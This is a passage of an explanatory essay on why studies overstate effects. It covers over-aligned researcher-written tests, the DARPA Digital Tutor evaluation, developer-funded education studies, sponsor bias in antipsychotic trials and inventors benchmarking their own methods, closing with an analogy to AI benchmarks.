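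On real tests, the measured effect sometimes depends heavily on a single question. Gilbert and Soland describe a 24-word vocabulary test from an American reading programme for first-graders. The average effect was about 0.5 SD, but the effect on the word "settle" was more than 3 SD. If every word counts equally, leaving out "settle" would reduce the average to about 0.39 SD. The programme reportedly did not teach "settle" directly, so a reviewer who compared the test with the lesson plans would probably have seen nothing wrong with including the word. In another trial they cite, removing one question cut the effect by 40 per cent.

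### How much of the gap item-specific effects explain

Halpin, in *How Sensitive Are Treatment Effects to the Specific Outcome Measure Used?*, gives the example of a programme that had an effect of 0.30 SD on a researcher-made test and 0.05 SD on an independent one. He attributes 68 per cent of the discrepancy between the two kinds of test to item-level bias, which would be 0.17 SD of the 0.25 SD gap in this example. In a second example, an effect of 0.157 SD fell to 0.055 SD when he used the estimate that discounts unusual questions.

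Analyses across many trials give smaller shares, and the latest gives the smallest.

| Analysis | Data | Gap between researchers' and independent tests | Gap after allowing for item-level differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpin and Gilbert, 2024 | 34 data sets, 22 trials | 0.30 SD | 0.16 SD |
| Gilbert and Soland, 2024 version | 45 effect sizes, 30 studies | 0.24 SD | 0.15 SD |
| Gilbert and Soland, 2026 version | 54 effect sizes, 32 studies | 0.14 SD | 0.12 SD |

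Halpin and Gilbert allowed for the discrepancy between their two estimates in each data set. Gilbert and Soland allowed for how much the effects varied between questions. Their 2024 version also allowed for whether the effects were concentrated on easy or hard questions. These factors explain nearly half of the gap in the first row, about 40 per cent in the second and 15 per cent in the third. The three analyses draw on many of the same trials, so their results are not independent.

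Most of the change between the two versions of Gilbert and Soland's paper comes from the independent tests. Gilbert and Soland dropped seven outcomes, mostly about attitudes and social development, and added 16 others. The average effect on researchers' tests fell only from 0.26 to 0.24 SD, while the average on independent tests rose from 0.02 to 0.10 SD. In the new version, 12 of the 19 independent tests come from two papers, one on Indian schools and one on an American kindergarten curriculum, so the average on independent tests could easily change again.

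Few of the studies in this collection supplied question-level data from both kinds of test, so Gilbert and Soland were mostly comparing one programme on a researcher's test with a different programme on an independent test. Researchers had evaluated a school reform in Liberia with one of the independent tests, Raven's Progressive Matrices, which measures reasoning with abstract patterns. A small effect on such a test is weak evidence of how much reading or mathematics the pupils learned. Wolf and Harbatkin's figure of 0.24 to 0.32 SD is a better estimate of the gap because they compared tests within studies and used many more studies.

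Another weakness of Halpin and Gilbert's calculation is that it tries to explain the plain average by the difference between that average and a second estimate. A chance error that raises the plain average will often raise the difference too, which makes the explanation look better than it is. Halpin and Gilbert call their result tentative because the sample is small. The two estimates differed by more than chance would readily explain in eight of the 34 data sets. In 11, no question stood out enough for the method to discard it completely.

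Even so, over-alignment may account for more than 15 per cent of the gap. The analyses can detect it only if it affects some questions more than others. If an evaluator builds every question around the programme, the effects will all be large and similar, and a statistical model will treat them as a real improvement in the skill. The unexplained 0.12 SD in the latest version could include a good deal of this kind of over-alignment.

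Neither trial size nor the choice of skills fully explains the gap. Larger trials tend to report smaller effects, perhaps because small trials are more likely to be published when their results are good. But when Gilbert and Soland allowed for the number of pupils, the gap stayed at 0.14 SD. Researchers may also prefer to test skills that are quick to teach, such as naming letters. But Gilbert and Soland cite a review of educational apps for young children that found larger effects on researchers' tests even after allowing for the kind of skill tested.

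### When the independent test misses the gain

Researchers can reasonably defend writing their own tests because a broad standardised test may cover very little of what the programme taught. Suppose a class spends a term on fractions and its pupils improve by 0.4 SD on questions about fractions. If only four of the 16 questions on the standardised test involve fractions and the pupils do no better on the others, the average effect will be 0.1 SD. The programme will look weak even though the pupils learned a lot about fractions. Gilbert and Soland call such a test under-aligned.

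Halpin and Gilbert simulated this problem using a 16-question test, with 500 pupils in each group and a programme that improved the skill by 0.4 SD. When the programme had no effect on answers to half the questions, the simple average of the effects across all the questions fell to about 0.2 SD. Their statistical test detected this difference between questions in 75 per cent of the simulated trials.

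However, the test cannot show which questions are the right ones. In an American trial of a mathematics programme for fifth-graders, the 13 questions fell into two groups, and the programme had a clearly larger effect on one than on the other. Halpin and Gilbert say that the questions with larger effects may have been over-aligned with the programme, or the others under-aligned. The two groups may also have covered different topics or differed in difficulty. To choose between these explanations, someone has to read the questions and decide what they should measure.

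Variation between questions can even be useful. SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, mostly change the answers about mood on depression questionnaires and have less effect on those about physical symptoms such as appetite. This fits what doctors know about how the drugs work, and the improvement in mood is still real. Similarly, a reading programme might help pupils with some kinds of text and not others, which a teacher would want to know.

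A broad test also requires a much larger trial. A trial needs about 50 pupils per group for an effect of 0.4 SD to be twice the typical chance gap between two groups, and about 800 per group for an effect of 0.1 SD. A small team with a narrow programme may have no realistic chance of detecting a gain on a standardised test, so a null result on that test would not show that the programme had failed.

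The defence works for judging whether pupils learned what the programme taught. It is less convincing for deciding whether a school should adopt the programme, because pupils in the comparison group were learning something too. If they studied geometry while the others studied fractions, the programme will look better on a fractions test and worse on a geometry test. An evaluator who reports only the fractions test leaves out the geometry that pupils in the programme missed. A broad test covers both subjects, but measures each less precisely.

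A fractions test written by someone outside the project would avoid part of this dilemma. It would be a narrow independent test in Wolf and Harbatkin's sense, close enough to what the programme teaches to detect a real gain but without questions chosen by the programme's evaluators. Schools could look at its results alongside those of a broad test. If the programme raises scores on the evaluators' test but not on the outside fractions test, the pupils have probably learned particular exercises. If it raises scores on both but not on the broad test, they have probably learned fractions and little else.

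### What the clearinghouses accept

The What Works Clearinghouse judges a test mainly by its content, so an evaluator's test can still count if it is not over-aligned. In mathematics, however, it can count only towards a supplementary finding. Evidence for ESSA, named after the US Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, is stricter. It excludes all tests made by researchers or developers, whatever their quality, because Slavin and his colleagues believe such tests "enormously overstate effect sizes".

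The stricter rule discards useful information, and some subjects and languages may have no independent test. The rule would remove 35 of the 54 results in Gilbert and Soland's 2026 data, including those on mathematics and English in Ghana and on arithmetic in Malawi.

The advantage of the stricter rule is that reviewers can apply it without seeing the questions. How well a reviewer can judge a test's content depends on their access to it, and Halpin lists limited access to assessment materials among the difficulties of his project. Even with full access, a reviewer would probably have accepted the vocabulary test containing "settle". The average gap is at least 0.24 SD, so a school choosing between programmes has good reason to prefer the stricter rule, at least when it cannot see the evaluators' questions.

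Publishing the results for each question would make that caution less necessary. Gilbert and Soland ask researchers to release pupils' answers or, where privacy prevents this, the estimated effect on each question. They also advise evaluators who write their own tests to cover the whole skill and check whether a few questions account for most of the effect. Rossiter and colleagues also argue for publishing raw gains, partly so that reviewers can allow for differences in test design. Halpin and Gilbert hope that statistical checks will eventually replace rules about who wrote a test. For now, a test on which every question favours the programme equally would pass the checks, but Evidence for ESSA's rule would exclude it if the evaluators had written it.

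## What happens when both faults occur in one study?

The DARPA Digital Tutor is a computer program that trained US Navy recruits to maintain ships' computer networks. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for it, and the company Acuitus built it. The developers had 24 experts teach a 16-week course to a few sailors, mostly one to one, and then wrote software to imitate their teaching. The software gave sailors problems on working Navy systems, tracked what each of them did and prompted them for explanations. In the main evaluation, in 2012, participants were not randomly assigned to courses, and the developer supplied some of the written test questions. Selection bias and over-alignment could therefore both have inflated the results, which were among the largest in research on teaching.

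### The results and the two standard deviations

Fletcher and Morrison carried out the evaluation for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, and describe it in *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (2014). They compared 12 graduates of the tutor with 12 graduates of a 35-week classroom course and 12 technicians with an average of more than nine years in the fleet. Teams of three spent two and a half days repairing faults on copies of ships' networks, and Navy experts awarded up to five points for each repair. The teams then looked for security weaknesses. Each person also took a 272-question written test and had an interview with Navy experts.

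| Average score | Tutor | Fleet technicians | Classroom | Tutor's lead over technicians | Tutor's lead over classroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting (points per team) | 132.4 | 70.0 | 49.5 | 4.19 SD | 7.98 SD |
| Written test (out of about 350) | 271.5 | 132.1 | 164.0 | 3.11 SD | 3.54 SD |
| Interview (0 to 5) | 2.65 | 1.93 | 2.11 | 1.07 SD | 0.89 SD |
| Security exercise (% of points) | 44.4 | 69.2 | 45.1 | −0.97 SD | −0.03 SD |

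The effect size of 4.19 SD is measured against the spread of team totals, with only four teams in each group, so it doesn't directly show that the average recruit had overtaken practically every experienced technician. Teams differ less than individuals do, because strong and weak members partly cancel out. If a team's score behaved like the average of three unrelated people's scores, the lead would be 4.19/√3, or about 2.4 SD, on the scale of individual sailors. Four teams are also too few to measure the spread well.

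The same evaluators had earlier obtained a much smaller figure from the same repairs. *DARPA Digital Tutor* (Morrison and Fletcher, 2012) divided the lead over the technicians by the spread of scores from one fault to the next and reported 0.85 SD. *A Digital Tutor for Accelerating Technical Expertise* (Fletcher and Casebeer, 2014) put the lead at 0.74 SD. These figures are no easier to compare with results from schools, because the spread between faults partly reflects differences in their difficulty.

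The number of repairs is easier to interpret. The tutored teams fixed 104 of the 140 faults they attempted, the technicians 52 of 100, and the classroom graduates 33 of 87. The evaluators scored every group out of 140 faults, the number the tutored teams had attempted, and gave zero for any fault a team never reached. On that basis the technicians averaged 2.0 points per fault, against 3.8 for the tutored teams, but the technicians averaged 2.8 on the faults they attempted. More than two-fifths of the gap therefore came from faults the technicians never reached, although speed does matter on a ship.

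### How sailors got into the study

The evaluators do not mention recruits volunteering for the tutor, so there is no reason to assume self-selection. They also do not explain how the Navy decided who took which course. The tutored recruits had no visible head start in general ability: they averaged 80.8 on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which the military gives to applicants, while the classroom group averaged 84.2.

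The Navy seems to have picked strong comparison groups. The classroom graduates were the first 12 in a class of 30 to pass a certification exam. According to Fletcher and Morrison, commanders chose the technicians as their most capable people, although the 2012 report calls them representative of technicians with their level of experience.

The choice of the 12 tutored recruits is more troubling. Fletcher and Casebeer say that six were drawn at random from each of two classes of 20. But 26 of their classmates took the same written test, and Morrison and Fletcher report that the chosen 12 beat them by 62 points, or 1.73 SD. A random draw would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 tries. The evaluators don't explain the gap, but somebody may have picked the best recruits, or those who knew they would be competing may have prepared harder.

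The classmates still beat the fleet technicians by 2.00 SD and the classroom graduates who had not been picked for the contest by 1.12 SD. A fairer comparison includes both chosen and unchosen sailors. The 38 tutor graduates who took the test led the 29 classroom graduates by about 1.7 SD, compared with 2.9 SD on the same scale when only the chosen sailors were counted.

### Who wrote the tests

Although the Institute for Defense Analyses was a third party, it put the written test together for this project, so the test was evaluator-written. The questions came from its own staff, Navy instructors and the tutor's developer, among others. Morrison and Fletcher do not say how many the developer wrote or whether the developer saw the rest. The institute's specialists and a Navy command checked that every question was relevant to Navy work, but a relevant question can still be unfair if only one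 of the courses covered the answer.

About half the test questions had appeared, almost unchanged, in a 2009 trial while the tutor was still under development, so the developer could have built lessons around them. If it had, the tutored recruits should have had a bigger lead over the classroom group on those questions than on the new ones. But adding up the published results by topic gives a lead of 28 per cent of the available points on the old questions and 32 per cent on the new ones. This does not rule out over-alignment, because the developer may have contributed to both sets of questions.

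Other results suggest that the test suited the tutor. In a 2010 trial, recruits who had used the tutor for only four weeks averaged 126 points on a written test, while ten Navy instructors averaged 96. Fletcher and Casebeer also cite a Navy review that found the tutor covered fewer of the Navy's training objectives than the classroom course, but in greater depth. A test with many in-depth questions on the objectives the tutor covered would favour it.

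The lead of 1.7 SD between the full groups is about 61 points, or roughly a sixth of the marks. If a sixth of the test covered material that only the tutor taught, and its graduates got all of that right while the others got none, those questions could account for the whole lead. Outsiders would struggle to check this. The software designer Andy Matuschak, in *DARPA Digital Tutor*, calls the published design details "too scant to build on" and complains that later papers recycle the 2014 text.

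One earlier result is hard to explain by a test that favored the course. In 2009, the Navy's school wrote an exam to compare its graduates with 15 sailors who were ten weeks into the original course, taught mostly by human tutors. The tutored sailors averaged 77.7 points and the school's graduates 39.7. If the school had a stake in the outcome, it was in its own graduates scoring higher. However, the result is better evidence for the course and one-to-one teaching than for the software that later replaced the human tutors.

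The troubleshooting exercise is better evidence about the software. The evaluators took the faults from about 20,000 requests for help that ships had sent to engineers ashore, so the developer did not invent them. But the tutored recruits had practised on similar live systems, so some of their advantage may have come from knowing the format.

Using those requests also put the fleet technicians at a disadvantage. Ships sent the requests because their own technicians had failed to solve the problem, so the exercise left out most of the faults that experienced people fix every day. The gap between technicians and recruits might have been much smaller on a sample of everything that goes wrong on a ship. The comparison with the classroom graduates does not have this problem, because the graduates had not yet served in the fleet.

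### How much of the lead survives

A head start in ability cannot explain the tutored group's lead on the written test. General ability correlated with written scores at 0.61 in the tutored group and 0.77 in the classroom group. With a correlation of 0.7, the tutored recruits would have needed to start 2.4 SD ahead in ability to finish 1.7 SD ahead on the test. The 12 whose ability scores are known started slightly behind. If a hidden trait such as motivation correlated with the test score at 0.3, the tutored recruits would have needed an impossible head start of 5.7 SD in that trait.

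A rough check is to subtract about 0.4 SD from the study's effect size for self-selection and 0.5 SD for an evaluator-written test. Both figures are near the top of the range of biases found in education.

| Written test, tutor against classroom | Lead |
|---|---|
| The 12 chosen from each course | 2.9 SD |
| Everyone who took the test | 1.7 SD |
| Minus 0.4 SD for a head start | 1.3 SD |
| Minus a further 0.5 SD for the test | 0.8 SD |

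A lead of 0.8 SD would be impressive for a course less than half as long. But the 0.5 SD comes from studies of school subjects, and a technical test could favour one course by much more, so the written test alone cannot show how much better the tutor was.

The developer had less influence over the interviews. The Navy experts asked a common opening question and then chose their own, and at first they did not know which course a recruit had taken. In the interviews, the tutored group led the classroom group by 0.89 SD, about a quarter of its lead on the written test. The lead may be smaller partly because interviews are a less reliable measure. The interviews also covered only the chosen 12, who were apparently better than their classmates.

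The security exercise offers another check on whether the tutored recruits were simply stronger from the start. The expert who was meant to teach them security left soon after the original course began, and the developers never found a proper replacement, so they learned the subject largely from lectures. Stronger recruits should still have outscored the classroom group, but they did no better. However, the tutored teams' scores varied so much that the margin of error is about 30 percentage points, so they could still have had a considerable head start. The classroom graduates had also studied for a security certificate, which may have raised their scores.

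The best support for the tutor comes from a 2010 trial that tested people individually. Twenty recruits who had used an unfinished version for seven weeks averaged 26.6 points on 15 faults from the same collection of requests, while twenty graduates of a 19-week classroom course averaged 5.7. The lead was 1.86 SD, although the tutored recruits had scored about eight points lower on the military's ability test. Ordinary selection bias seems unlikely to explain this result, and the faults were real. The tutor probably taught recruits to repair Navy networks much better than the classroom courses did. The evidence that it made them better than experienced technicians is much weaker, because the exercise consisted of problems that such technicians had already failed to solve.

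### The veterans' programme

In 2013, the Department of Veterans Affairs paid for 100 veterans, most of them unemployed, to take an 18-week version of the course. The main outcomes were whether they found work and how much it paid. Employers decided both, so the developer could not tailor them to its lessons as it could a written test.

Self-selection, however, was strong. Fletcher and Casebeer report that 2,408 veterans registered and 837 completed the application, which they call a test of "interest, grit, and determination". About 200 met the entry requirements. Fletcher (2017), in *About this Workshop*, reports that the 100 who got places averaged 87 on the military's ability test, well above most young Americans. Forty-four of them had a bachelor's degree. Many people like that would have found a job within a year or two anyway.

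Ninety-seven students finished the course, and nearly all who looked for work found it. Reports of their average starting pay differ. *Digital Tutors Accelerate Acquisition of Technical Expertise* (Fletcher, 2017) gives $73,000, and the 2014 conference paper gives $65,000. *Digital Tutor Veterans Pilot Program* (Lepper and Newkirk, 2017) gives $54,500 before bonuses, rising to $73,400 over the next few years. That paper's survey also covered 29 later students, which may explain part of the difference.

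Newkirk worked for Acuitus, the tutor's maker, so the company helped collect the evidence for its own product's success. It also helped graduates write CVs and prepare for interviews, which may have raised their pay without making them better technicians. Lepper and Newkirk argue that the course brought graduates to the level of someone with five to ten years' experience and that sceptical employers underpaid them at first. Low starting pay is consistent with that explanation, but also with the simpler one that the graduates were capable beginners.

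The programme had no comparison group, although one may have been available. Lepper and Newkirk say the veterans were chosen at random from the qualified applicants. If so, a survey of the jobs and pay of the roughly 100 who qualified but were not chosen would have removed the self-selection bias. Without that comparison, the results show that motivated, able people with little background in computing could learn enough to get hired, but not how many would have done as well on another course.

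### When somebody else writes the test

Alpha School, an American private school where pupils learn academic subjects with AI-based tutoring software, has self-selected pupils, because families choose the school and pay for it. It doesn't write the test it reports, however. It measures progress with MAP Growth, which is made by the assessment organisation NWEA and used in schools across the country, so the test is less likely than the Navy's written test to be over-aligned with the teaching. But without a lottery among applicants, it is hard to tell whether high scores or fast progress are due to the software or to which pupils enrol.

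An outside test does not guarantee that a gain is broad, either. AIR's *Intelligent Tutoring Increases Workforce Certification Rates by 25%* (2026) describes tutoring software for people studying for exams run by CompTIA, an industry body that certifies computer technicians. Learners with access to the software were 25 per cent more likely to earn the certificate. The software's developers did not write the exam, but they built the software to prepare learners for its problem-solving questions. The gain helps people who need the certificate, but an employer would still want to know whether the extra certificate holders are better at the job.

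## Do people who test their own product against others get better results?

The maker of the Digital Tutor supplied some of the test questions and helped collect the evidence on its graduates' pay. Other developers of education programmes pay for studies, train the teachers who take part and decide whether to publish. Wolf and colleagues estimated that, within the same programme, the average effect was 1.7 times as large in studies the developer had run or funded as in independent ones. At that ratio, a programme with an effect of 0.20 SD in independent studies would show about 0.34 SD in studies by its developer.

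The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research* describes an earlier version of the analysis, which used 96 independent studies and 73 with a developer's involvement. Only 18 programmes had studies of both kinds, and for those the developers' studies tended to show gains 80 per cent larger. Comparing studies of the same programme largely answers the objection that developers might pay only for studies of programmes that work well, in which case larger effects would not be a sign of bias. The developers' studies also showed larger gains when Wolf compared studies with similar sample sizes, pupils of similar ages or similar kinds of programme.

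Two studies of the same programme can still differ. The developer may give teachers more help, or use its own test, which tends to raise the measured effect by itself. The ratio of 1.7 therefore covers everything that changes when a developer is involved, including some things that really help pupils.

Wolf counted a study as the developer's if the developer paid for it, even when an outside researcher did the work. Schools would struggle to apply the same rule, because reports did not always disclose their funding and Wolf often had to contact the researchers to find out who had paid.

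### Results that nobody publishes

Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers are more likely than independent researchers to "bury" disappointing results. A government agency or foundation that pays for a study usually expects a report even if the programme failed, but a company can keep the result to itself. Wolf suspects that companies call a failed trial a "pilot" and file it away.

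Jacob argues in *A framework for learning from null results* that the What Works Clearinghouse's collection probably lacks many unsuccessful trials, partly because developers prefer to publish favourable ones. Independent researchers leave results unpublished too. Alan Cheung and Robert Slavin reviewed 645 studies and found effects about twice as large in published articles as in unpublished documents, according to Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *RESEARCH Methods / Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021).

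Selective publication could produce a ratio like Wolf's even if every trial were sound. Suppose a programme raises scores by 0.10 SD, and its developer pays for many trials with 200 pupils in each group. Chance would typically move each trial's result about 0.10 SD above or below the true effect. If the developer publishes only the better half of the trials, the published effects will average about 0.18 SD, or 1.8 times the true effect.

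Developers can also drop pupils instead of whole trials. The reading specialist Timothy Shanahan recalled a study that removed struggling pupils who did not finish the programme from the treatment group, but kept the weak readers in the comparison group. Wolf found a developer's study that excluded some pupils after they had been randomly assigned to the treatment group. This can bring back the selection bias that random assignment is meant to prevent.

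### A large gain that shrank

A programme's effect can also fall sharply when the evaluators stay the same. IPEELL, an English writing programme, teaches pupils to plan, draft and revise writing about experiences such as school trips. Its first trial produced an effect of 0.76 SD, at the time the largest in any trial funded by the Education Endowment Foundation. The second produced 0.11 SD, according to Haslam's *Why you must beware of enormous effect sizes*. The Foundation's *IPEELL* summary lists Durham University and the York Trials Unit as the first trial's evaluators. The same two institutions evaluated the second, so a switch to independent evaluators cannot explain the fall.

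The first trial involved 261 pupils with low earlier attainment, and North American developers of the teaching method trained the teachers. The second covered 84 schools and slightly younger pupils of all abilities, and its trainers had never seen anyone teach IPEELL in a classroom. Among low-attaining pupils who used the programme for two years, the effect was 0.26 SD. Including pupils of all abilities may therefore explain about 0.15 SD of the 0.65 SD drop, and the other 0.50 SD would be due to the trainers, the pupils' ages and luck.

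Luck probably contributed to the drop, because the Education Endowment Foundation chose to repeat a trial with an exceptionally good result, and such results tend to be partly chance. But with about 130 pupils in each group, chance would typically produce a difference of roughly 0.12 SD between groups, or somewhat more if whole schools or classes were randomised together. That is too small to explain most of the drop. The foundation reports that the new trainers gave too few practical examples and did not fully demonstrate parts of the method.

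The first result may therefore have been a fair measure of IPEELL's effect on struggling writers when its developers train the teachers, but it did not predict well what would happen in schools that could not get those trainers. A developer's expertise can legitimately improve a product's results, but the people who later use the product may not have that expertise.

### Drug companies and their rivals' drugs

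Most education trials compare a programme with ordinary lessons. Drug companies often test their product directly against a competitor's, as AI companies do when they rank models. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres and colleagues, 2006) examined trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs with each other.

They found 42 such trials, 33 of which had drug company funding. In the abstracts of 30 of these, they replaced the drugs' names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B" and removed the doses. Two doctors who did not know who had funded the trials then judged which drug had done better. The sponsor's drug won in 27 of the 30 abstracts, and the doctors agreed on the winner every time. The sponsor's drug won in 19 of the 21 abstracts that had been peer reviewed, so peer review made no visible difference. If each drug had an even chance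 of winning, the sponsor's drug would win at least 27 out of 30 times less than once in 100,000 tries.

Head-to-head trials can expose bias in a way most education studies cannot. Suppose olanzapine works better than risperidone, and each manufacturer pays for ten trials. Olanzapine should win most of the trials whoever paid, so the sponsor's drug should win only about half of the 20. Drug quality can't easily explain a 90 per cent win rate for sponsors when companies on both sides are paying for trials. Heres and colleagues found trials of the same two drugs that reached opposite conclusions, depending on the sponsor.

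Opposite conclusions can both be correct if the trials were designed to answer different questions. A company whose drug causes little weight gain can test it against one that causes a lot, measure weight, and get a favorable result. Heres and colleagues object to such trials because everyone knows the result in advance. The finding about weight may be accurate, but a doctor can't tell from it which drug is better overall.

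Many of the trials gave the competing drug at a questionable dose. By the mid-1990s, studies had shown that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more side effects without more benefit. Its manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in some of its trials, while several competitors' trials allowed 10 or 12 mg. Other trials limited olanzapine to 15 mg, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. Doctors also have to raise the dose of some drugs gradually, so a short trial can end before these drugs have had their full effect.

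The choice of patients can also bias a trial against an older drug. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when researchers tested several of its rivals against it. Some patients had probably already taken it without success, and researchers seldom reported whether they had excluded them. Including such patients would make risperidone look less effective than it is for someone who has never tried it. The fleet technicians in the Digital Tutor study had a similar disadvantage.

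Sponsors could also gain an advantage from how a trial was analysed and reported. In one trial, a drug counted as equally effective if it achieved just over 60 per cent of its competitor's benefit. Researchers can also analyse only the patients who stayed in a trial, or include those who left by carrying forward their last recorded score. Heres and colleagues warn that authors may present whichever analysis gives the better result. Some reports described the results that favoured the sponsor in detail and put the others in a short sentence at the end.

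Heres and colleagues could not prove that any of these choices had changed a result, because that would require repeating a trial with the choice corrected. They thought most of the faults were subtle rather than deliberate. They also noted that company-funded trials often used better methods than independent ones. The nine trials without company funding had only 9 to 113 patients per group, so many were too small to detect a moderate difference.

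A result that favors the sponsor's drug may also be correct. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later combined 78 such trials with 13,558 participants. Olanzapine reduced symptoms more than risperidone or quetiapine did, and risperidone more than quetiapine. This agrees with two of the three results in the title of Heres and colleagues' paper, but not with quetiapine beating olanzapine. Combining trials gives a consistent order where the separate trials contradicted each other, but it does not remove the sponsors' influence, especially if one company has paid for more trials than another.

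Heres and colleagues suggested reducing the bias from the choice of doses by asking the competitor how to use its drug, because the manufacturer knows the drug best. AI companies face a similar problem when they choose the prompts, tools and time limits for a rival's model.

### Researchers and their own methods

The closest parallel to an AI benchmark comes from research on data analysis methods. Researchers who invent a method usually publish it with a comparison in which they choose the data, run the competing methods and calculate the scores themselves. *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences* (Boulesteix and Eugster, 2018) notes that hundreds of papers over twelve years introduced new ways of classifying patients from gene data, and that almost all of them reported that the new method beat the existing ones.

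Boulesteix and Eugster do not regard these as proper comparison studies. They call a comparison neutral if its main purpose is to compare methods rather than introduce one, its authors are reasonably impartial, and those authors choose the data, methods and measures of success on rational grounds. Someone who published one of the methods six months earlier is less likely to be impartial than a consultant who has often used several of them.

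Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, tested how methods perform outside their inventors' own evaluations. For each of two jobs, they took two papers that had each introduced a method, giving four methods in all. After reproducing both papers' results, they tested each method with the other paper's data, competitors and measures of success. They looked for papers with published, working code for the whole comparison, which most of the papers they considered did not have.

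PINSPlus and NEMO are methods for dividing cancer patients into groups using molecular data, in the hope of finding subtypes of the disease. One measure of success was the number of data sets in which a method found groups of patients with clearly different survival. SFMEB and MBCdeg are methods for finding genes that are more active in one condition than in another. Their developers tested them mainly on simulated data, for which they knew the right answers.

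| Method | With its own authors' design | With the other paper's design |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | First of 4 methods, succeeding on 25 of 34 data sets | Among the worst 3 of 8 methods on survival |
| NEMO | First of 8 methods on survival | First of 4 methods, succeeding on 16 of 34 data sets |
| SFMEB | First in 13 of 15 simulations | Last in 17 of 24 simulations, first in 5 |
| MBCdeg | Good overall, with failures when most genes differed | Last in 10 of 15 simulations, second in 4 |

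Three of the four methods did worse in comparisons that their own authors had not designed. On survival, PINSPlus succeeded on 25 data sets and NEMO on 16 in the comparison designed by PINSPlus's authors. In the one designed by NEMO's authors, NEMO came first and PINSPlus was near the bottom. A reader of only one of the papers would have had no reason to expect the other result.

Nießl and colleagues then changed the data, the competitors and the measures one at a time. The data made the most difference. PINSPlus came first on survival whenever they used the data from the PINSPlus paper, even with the NEMO paper's competitors and measures. The size of the data's effect was surprising because both papers took their data from the same public cancer archive. All ten cancers in the NEMO paper were also in the PINSPlus paper, where PINSPlus had succeeded on nine. The two teams had cleaned and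 filtered the records differently, and Nießl and colleagues think this explains most of the change in PINSPlus's results.

Four methods are too few to show how often this happens. Some decline was likely even if every inventor was impartial. Researchers tend to publish a method when it has done well, and part of that success is usually luck that does not carry over to new data. Nießl and colleagues may also have run the methods less skilfully than the inventors did, although they mostly kept the original settings. They don't accuse any inventor of favouring their own method, and they warn against treating the results as evidence that any of the methods is good or bad.

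NEMO held up best, and its developers had the least freedom to adjust the comparison. They had already published a study of the existing methods and added NEMO's results to it, so they chose the data and measures before they had NEMO's scores. This fits the idea that a comparison's result is more dependable when the data and measures are set in advance, though one method cannot prove it.

### How an honest comparison becomes unfair

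Researchers who compare their own method with others make many decisions, and several can favour their method without any fraud. The choice of data is probably the most important. Boulesteix and Eugster describe researchers who search for a data set on which their method performs best, or for a way of filtering the data that increases its lead. A researcher may believe that a data set is unsuitable if the new method fails on it, and look less critically at one where the method succeeds.

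The settings of the competing methods also matter. Both cancer papers included a competitor called SNF, but one allowed it to divide patients into at most five groups and the other into at most 15. They also ran it for different numbers of steps, 10 and 30. Nießl and colleagues compared the two versions and found that the results differed considerably, though neither version was consistently better. An author could defend either choice and would rarely need to explain it.

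Authors also choose which competitors to include, and they may leave out the best one, perhaps because it is less well known or difficult to run. The MBCdeg paper, by contrast, included a less familiar method, TCC, alongside the two most popular ones. It also used data generated with TCC's own software, on which TCC could be expected to do well. A win over TCC was therefore more convincing than a win over the popular methods alone.

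Most researchers spend more effort on their own method than on its competitors. Boulesteix and Eugster write that if a programming error gives a competitor a bad score, researchers tend to accept the score, but they would keep looking for the error if their own method had scored badly. Errors do not always favour the researcher's own method. The software used in SFMEB's original evaluation miscalculated some of the scores. Nießl and colleagues found that the mistake had made the competitors look better, so SFMEB's true lead was larger than reported.

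Developers also decide when to stop improving their method. They try a version, look at its score, change something and try again. Suppose a developer tries up to ten versions, all exactly as good as a competitor, and the scores differ only by independent chance errors. The competitor is tested once, and the developer stops at the first version that beats it. The developer fails only if the competitor's score is the highest of all 11, which happens one time in 11, and so can report a victory 91 per cent of the time without having improved the method.

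In practice, successive versions often do improve, and their errors are not independent, because developers test them on the same data. Developers also keep the changes that raise their score on those data sets, and some of these changes will not help on other data. Nießl and colleagues recommend testing the finished method under a fresh design, preferably one that other researchers have already used.

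### What neutral authors cannot prevent

Even impartial researchers have to make choices that affect the ranking. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, recalculated the rankings from a study of 13 methods for predicting patients' survival, using eight subsets of the data, two measures of accuracy and four ways of dealing with runs in which a method crashed. These options allow 64 different analyses, and researchers must also choose how to combine the results from different data sets.

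How researchers treat crashes can decide which method wins. On one of the study's measures, a perfect prediction scores 0 and a guess scores 0.25, so lower is better. Suppose method A crashes in 30 per cent of runs and averages 0.15 on the rest, while method B never crashes and averages 0.17. If the researchers ignore the crashes, A wins. If they count each crash as a guess, A's average becomes 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.18, and B wins. Nießl and colleagues found no agreed rule for such cases, and many studies do not report which rule they used.

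They think very few researchers intend to cheat, but they quote a warning that "even an honest person is a master of self-deception". An impartial author may still hope for a clear winner, or expect a familiar method to do well. Readers can't tell from the published paper whether the researchers chose the measure before or after seeing the results.

Neutral studies are often too small as well. Boulesteix and Eugster note that many use no more than 10 to 15 data sets, although a method's relative performance varies greatly between data sets. Two careful teams can therefore reach different rankings. Boulesteix and Eugster suggest combining the results of many neutral studies, as medical researchers do with trials.

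Where no neutral study exists, a reader could ignore the authors' own method and compare only the competing methods, since the authors have less reason to favour one of these over another. Boulesteix and Eugster advise caution, because authors usually spend most of their effort on their own method and may have run some of the others badly.

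## Does a model trained for the task resemble a pupil from a special class?

Nießl and colleagues didn't need random assignment to compare PINSPlus with NEMO, because both methods were finished and the question was which did better on the same data. The same is true of ranking finished AI models. A firm that wants help with tax forms can give two models the same forms and count the mistakes. It needs only the difference between the two counts, so there is no missing score to estimate. It doesn't matter whether the better model succeeded because of clever engineering, more computing power or months of practice on tax forms.

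The reasons for a model's score matter once someone uses it to support a broader claim. Suppose a developer says that its model's lead proves its training method is good. Developers choose their own methods and also differ in money, data and staff, so the lead may be due to those differences instead, much as keen volunteers can make a class look more effective than it is. To isolate the method's effect, a researcher would need to know what the same model would have scored with a rival's training.

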